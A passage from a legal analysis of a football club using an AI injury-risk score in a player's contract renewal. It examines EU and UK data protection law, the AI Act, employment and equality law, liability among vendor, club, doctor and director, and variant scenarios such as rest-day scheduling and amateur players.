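The defender's case would depend on whether the director's involvement was meaningful. The act requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of work for the human. Ministers can specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. If the director opened her page, saw 62% and clicked "decline", his involvement was hardly meaningful. If he watched her recent matches, asked the doctor whether she was fit and sometimes renewed players against the model's advice, his involvement was meaningful.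 It is harder to judge a director who reads each file for ten minutes and nearly always agrees with the score.

Under EU law, such a director probably counts as drawing strongly on the score. In Britain, the club could argue that ten minutes of reading is real involvement, and British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, because the Court of Justice issued it after Brexit. The British test is closer to what matters because it depends on what the person did, but the European test is easier for an outsider to apply, since an outsider can learn more about a director's habits from a list of scores and outcomes than from the director's own description.

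*Innovation in Sport*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, expects closer scrutiny of such tools in Britain even without an AI Act. It notes that a club's obligations depend on how the tool works and how staff use its outputs. It also warns that company directors, who must exercise reasonable care and skill, may have to understand the risks of AI that influences decisions about players' welfare. These directors are the board members who approved the purchase, so they can't leave everything to the sporting director.

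Employment law may help the defender more than data law. In Britain, the expiry of a fixed-term contract without renewal counts as a dismissal. Once she has worked for the club long enough to qualify, she can claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal would examine whether the club had a fair reason and acted reasonably. The club would be in a weak position if its director relied on an untested score and never gave her a chance to correct her injury history. If she won, the tribunal would usually award her money rather than return her to the team.

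The Equality Act 2010 protects her in fewer cases. If the model treated a season she missed because of pregnancy as evidence that she was often unavailable, the club could be liable for discrimination even if no one intended it. A predicted injury alone would rarely count as a disability, because the legal definition depends mainly on how an existing or past impairment affects everyday activities.

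### Vendor, club, doctor and director

In the original example, most of the legal responsibility falls on the club. It chose to use health data for contracts, it employs the director, and it made the decision. Under the GDPR, the club is the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it can't transfer this role by describing the vendor as the expert.

Under the AI Act, the vendor has to manage risks, test for accuracy, document its methods and tell the club what the model can't do. If it sold a model for contract decisions in women's football after testing it only on men, the first failure would be the vendor's. Its role under the GDPR depends more on what it does with the data than on the label in its contract. A vendor that calculates scores only on the club's instructions is a processor, with limited duties. One that pools data from twenty clubs,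 builds its own profiles and sells scores to any buyer looks much more like SCHUFA, and would be a controller itself.

The doctor is responsible for keeping medical records accurate and confidential. If he gave the director her diagnosis without a lawful reason, he may have breached his professional duties. He isn't responsible for the refusal merely because the model used his notes, particularly if nobody told him it would.

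The director has to account to the club for a poor decision, but a player would normally bring her claim against the club.

For compensation, the GDPR is probably her best route among the EU rules. It covers both financial loss and distress caused by a breach, and if the club and the vendor are both responsible for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either. She still has to show that the breach harmed her. Suppose that without the score she had an even chance of a two-year renewal at €60,000 a year, and that she found another club that pays €40,000 a year. Her expected loss is 50% × 2 × €20,000, or €20,000, and a long lawsuit could easily cost more than that. Some national courts might award that much for a lost chance, and others might award nothing unless she proves that she would probably have got the contract.

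Mateša also discusses the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which extends liability for defective products to software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it would cover the model. It compensates for harm such as physical injury, recognised psychological illness and damaged property, but not for a purely financial loss like the defender's. It would help a teammate whose hamstring tore because faulty software had recommended too much sprinting.

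The Commission had proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made such claims easier. If a company had broken a relevant duty and a link with the damage was reasonably likely, courts could have presumed that the AI caused the damage. They could also have ordered companies to disclose documents about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because member states couldn't agree, so the defender depends on her national courts' rules of evidence.

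Liability can also push staff to follow a model too closely. In one of Mateša's examples, a coach and club may be liable for negligence if the coach ignores a warning that a player is at high risk of a muscle injury and the player gets hurt. She also lists over-reliance on automated systems as a form of carelessness, so a coach could face a claim whether they ignore the score or follow it. When about five out of six flags are false alarms, ignoring one shouldn't count as careless by itself. A court would do better to ask whether the coach had a reason at the time, such as an examination that morning, and whether anyone had recorded it.

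### If the score is one of many inputs

Suppose the director also considers the defender's form, wages, age and a report from the coach, and often renews players with high scores. Article 22 probably no longer applies, because he doesn't draw strongly on the score. The health data rules still apply, because the club is using her medical history for a contract decision, and it needs a lawful basis for that however many other factors the director considers.

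Under the AI Act, the model remains high-risk if the vendor sells it for contract decisions, because its purpose hasn't changed and it still profiles the defender. She could ask under Article 86 what role the score played, but the less it mattered, the more easily the club could argue that it didn't base its decision on the score.

Whether a decision is automated depends less on the number of inputs than on who or what combines them. If a spreadsheet multiplies ten figures by fixed weights and the director signs whatever comes out, the process is as automated as it would be with one figure. The Commission's draft guidelines similarly treat several connected AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision about a person, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting its model into modules. A points table with fixed rules written by the club's staff would probably fall outside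 the AI Act because it isn't AI in the legal sense, but the GDPR would still apply.

### If the score only sets rest days

If the club uses a weekly score only to decide who trains lightly, and only the medical staff can see it, a missed training session is unlikely to affect the defender significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The exception for occupational medicine also fits much better, because a doctor is using the data to protect her health.

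The Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems that employers use "purely and exclusively for medical and safety reasons" from the employment entry. Under the same distinction, a system that measures heart rate and fatigue can be high-risk when an employer uses the measurements to evaluate performance. Mayolo and colleagues are therefore right about this version of the club, even though the players are professionals. The software could still be high-risk under separate rules, which apply from 2 August 2028, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification.

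The exemption applies only if the club uses the system "exclusively" for medical reasons, which is no longer true if the sporting director opens the rest-day dashboard before contract talks. The system can also affect pay. If its rest days keep the defender out of ten matches in a season, each with a €500 appearance bonus, she loses €5,000. The guidelines leave everyday management decisions out of the high-risk class but include those with a material effect on pay, and they don't specify how many missed bonuses count as material.

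The club could also send the information only to the player. Under the guidelines, software that supports workers and alerts nobody else is not high-risk, provided the employer doesn't use it to push them to produce more. The defender could then decide whether to talk to the physiotherapist, but the club wouldn't learn about warnings that players kept to themselves.

### If the player is an unpaid amateur

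A defender in a village team isn't a worker under the Commission's definition if she gets no pay. A model that helps the club decide whether to keep her therefore probably falls outside the employment entry, and she has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The answer changes if a professional club uses the model to decide whether to offer her a first contract, since that is recruitment. A paid apprentice in a club's academy would count as a worker, because the guidelines include apprenticeships.

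The GDPR protects amateurs too, so the club still needs a lawful basis for using her medical history. Her consent is more credible than an employee's because refusing doesn't put her income at risk, but it isn't freely given if the club drops everyone who refuses. Article 22 is harder to invoke because losing a place in an amateur team may not affect her as seriously as losing a job, although it could if the place came with a university scholarship.

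Children often have the least protection under employment rules, even though the evidence for scoring them is particularly poor. Mayolo and colleagues describe an attempt to predict injuries among 25 elite under-18 footballers from training data, blood tests, questionnaires and fitness tests. Only 11.1% of the model's injury predictions were correct. From December 2027, a professional whose club relied on such a model could demand an explanation under the AI Act, but a 14-year-old in an unpaid youth team probably couldn't.
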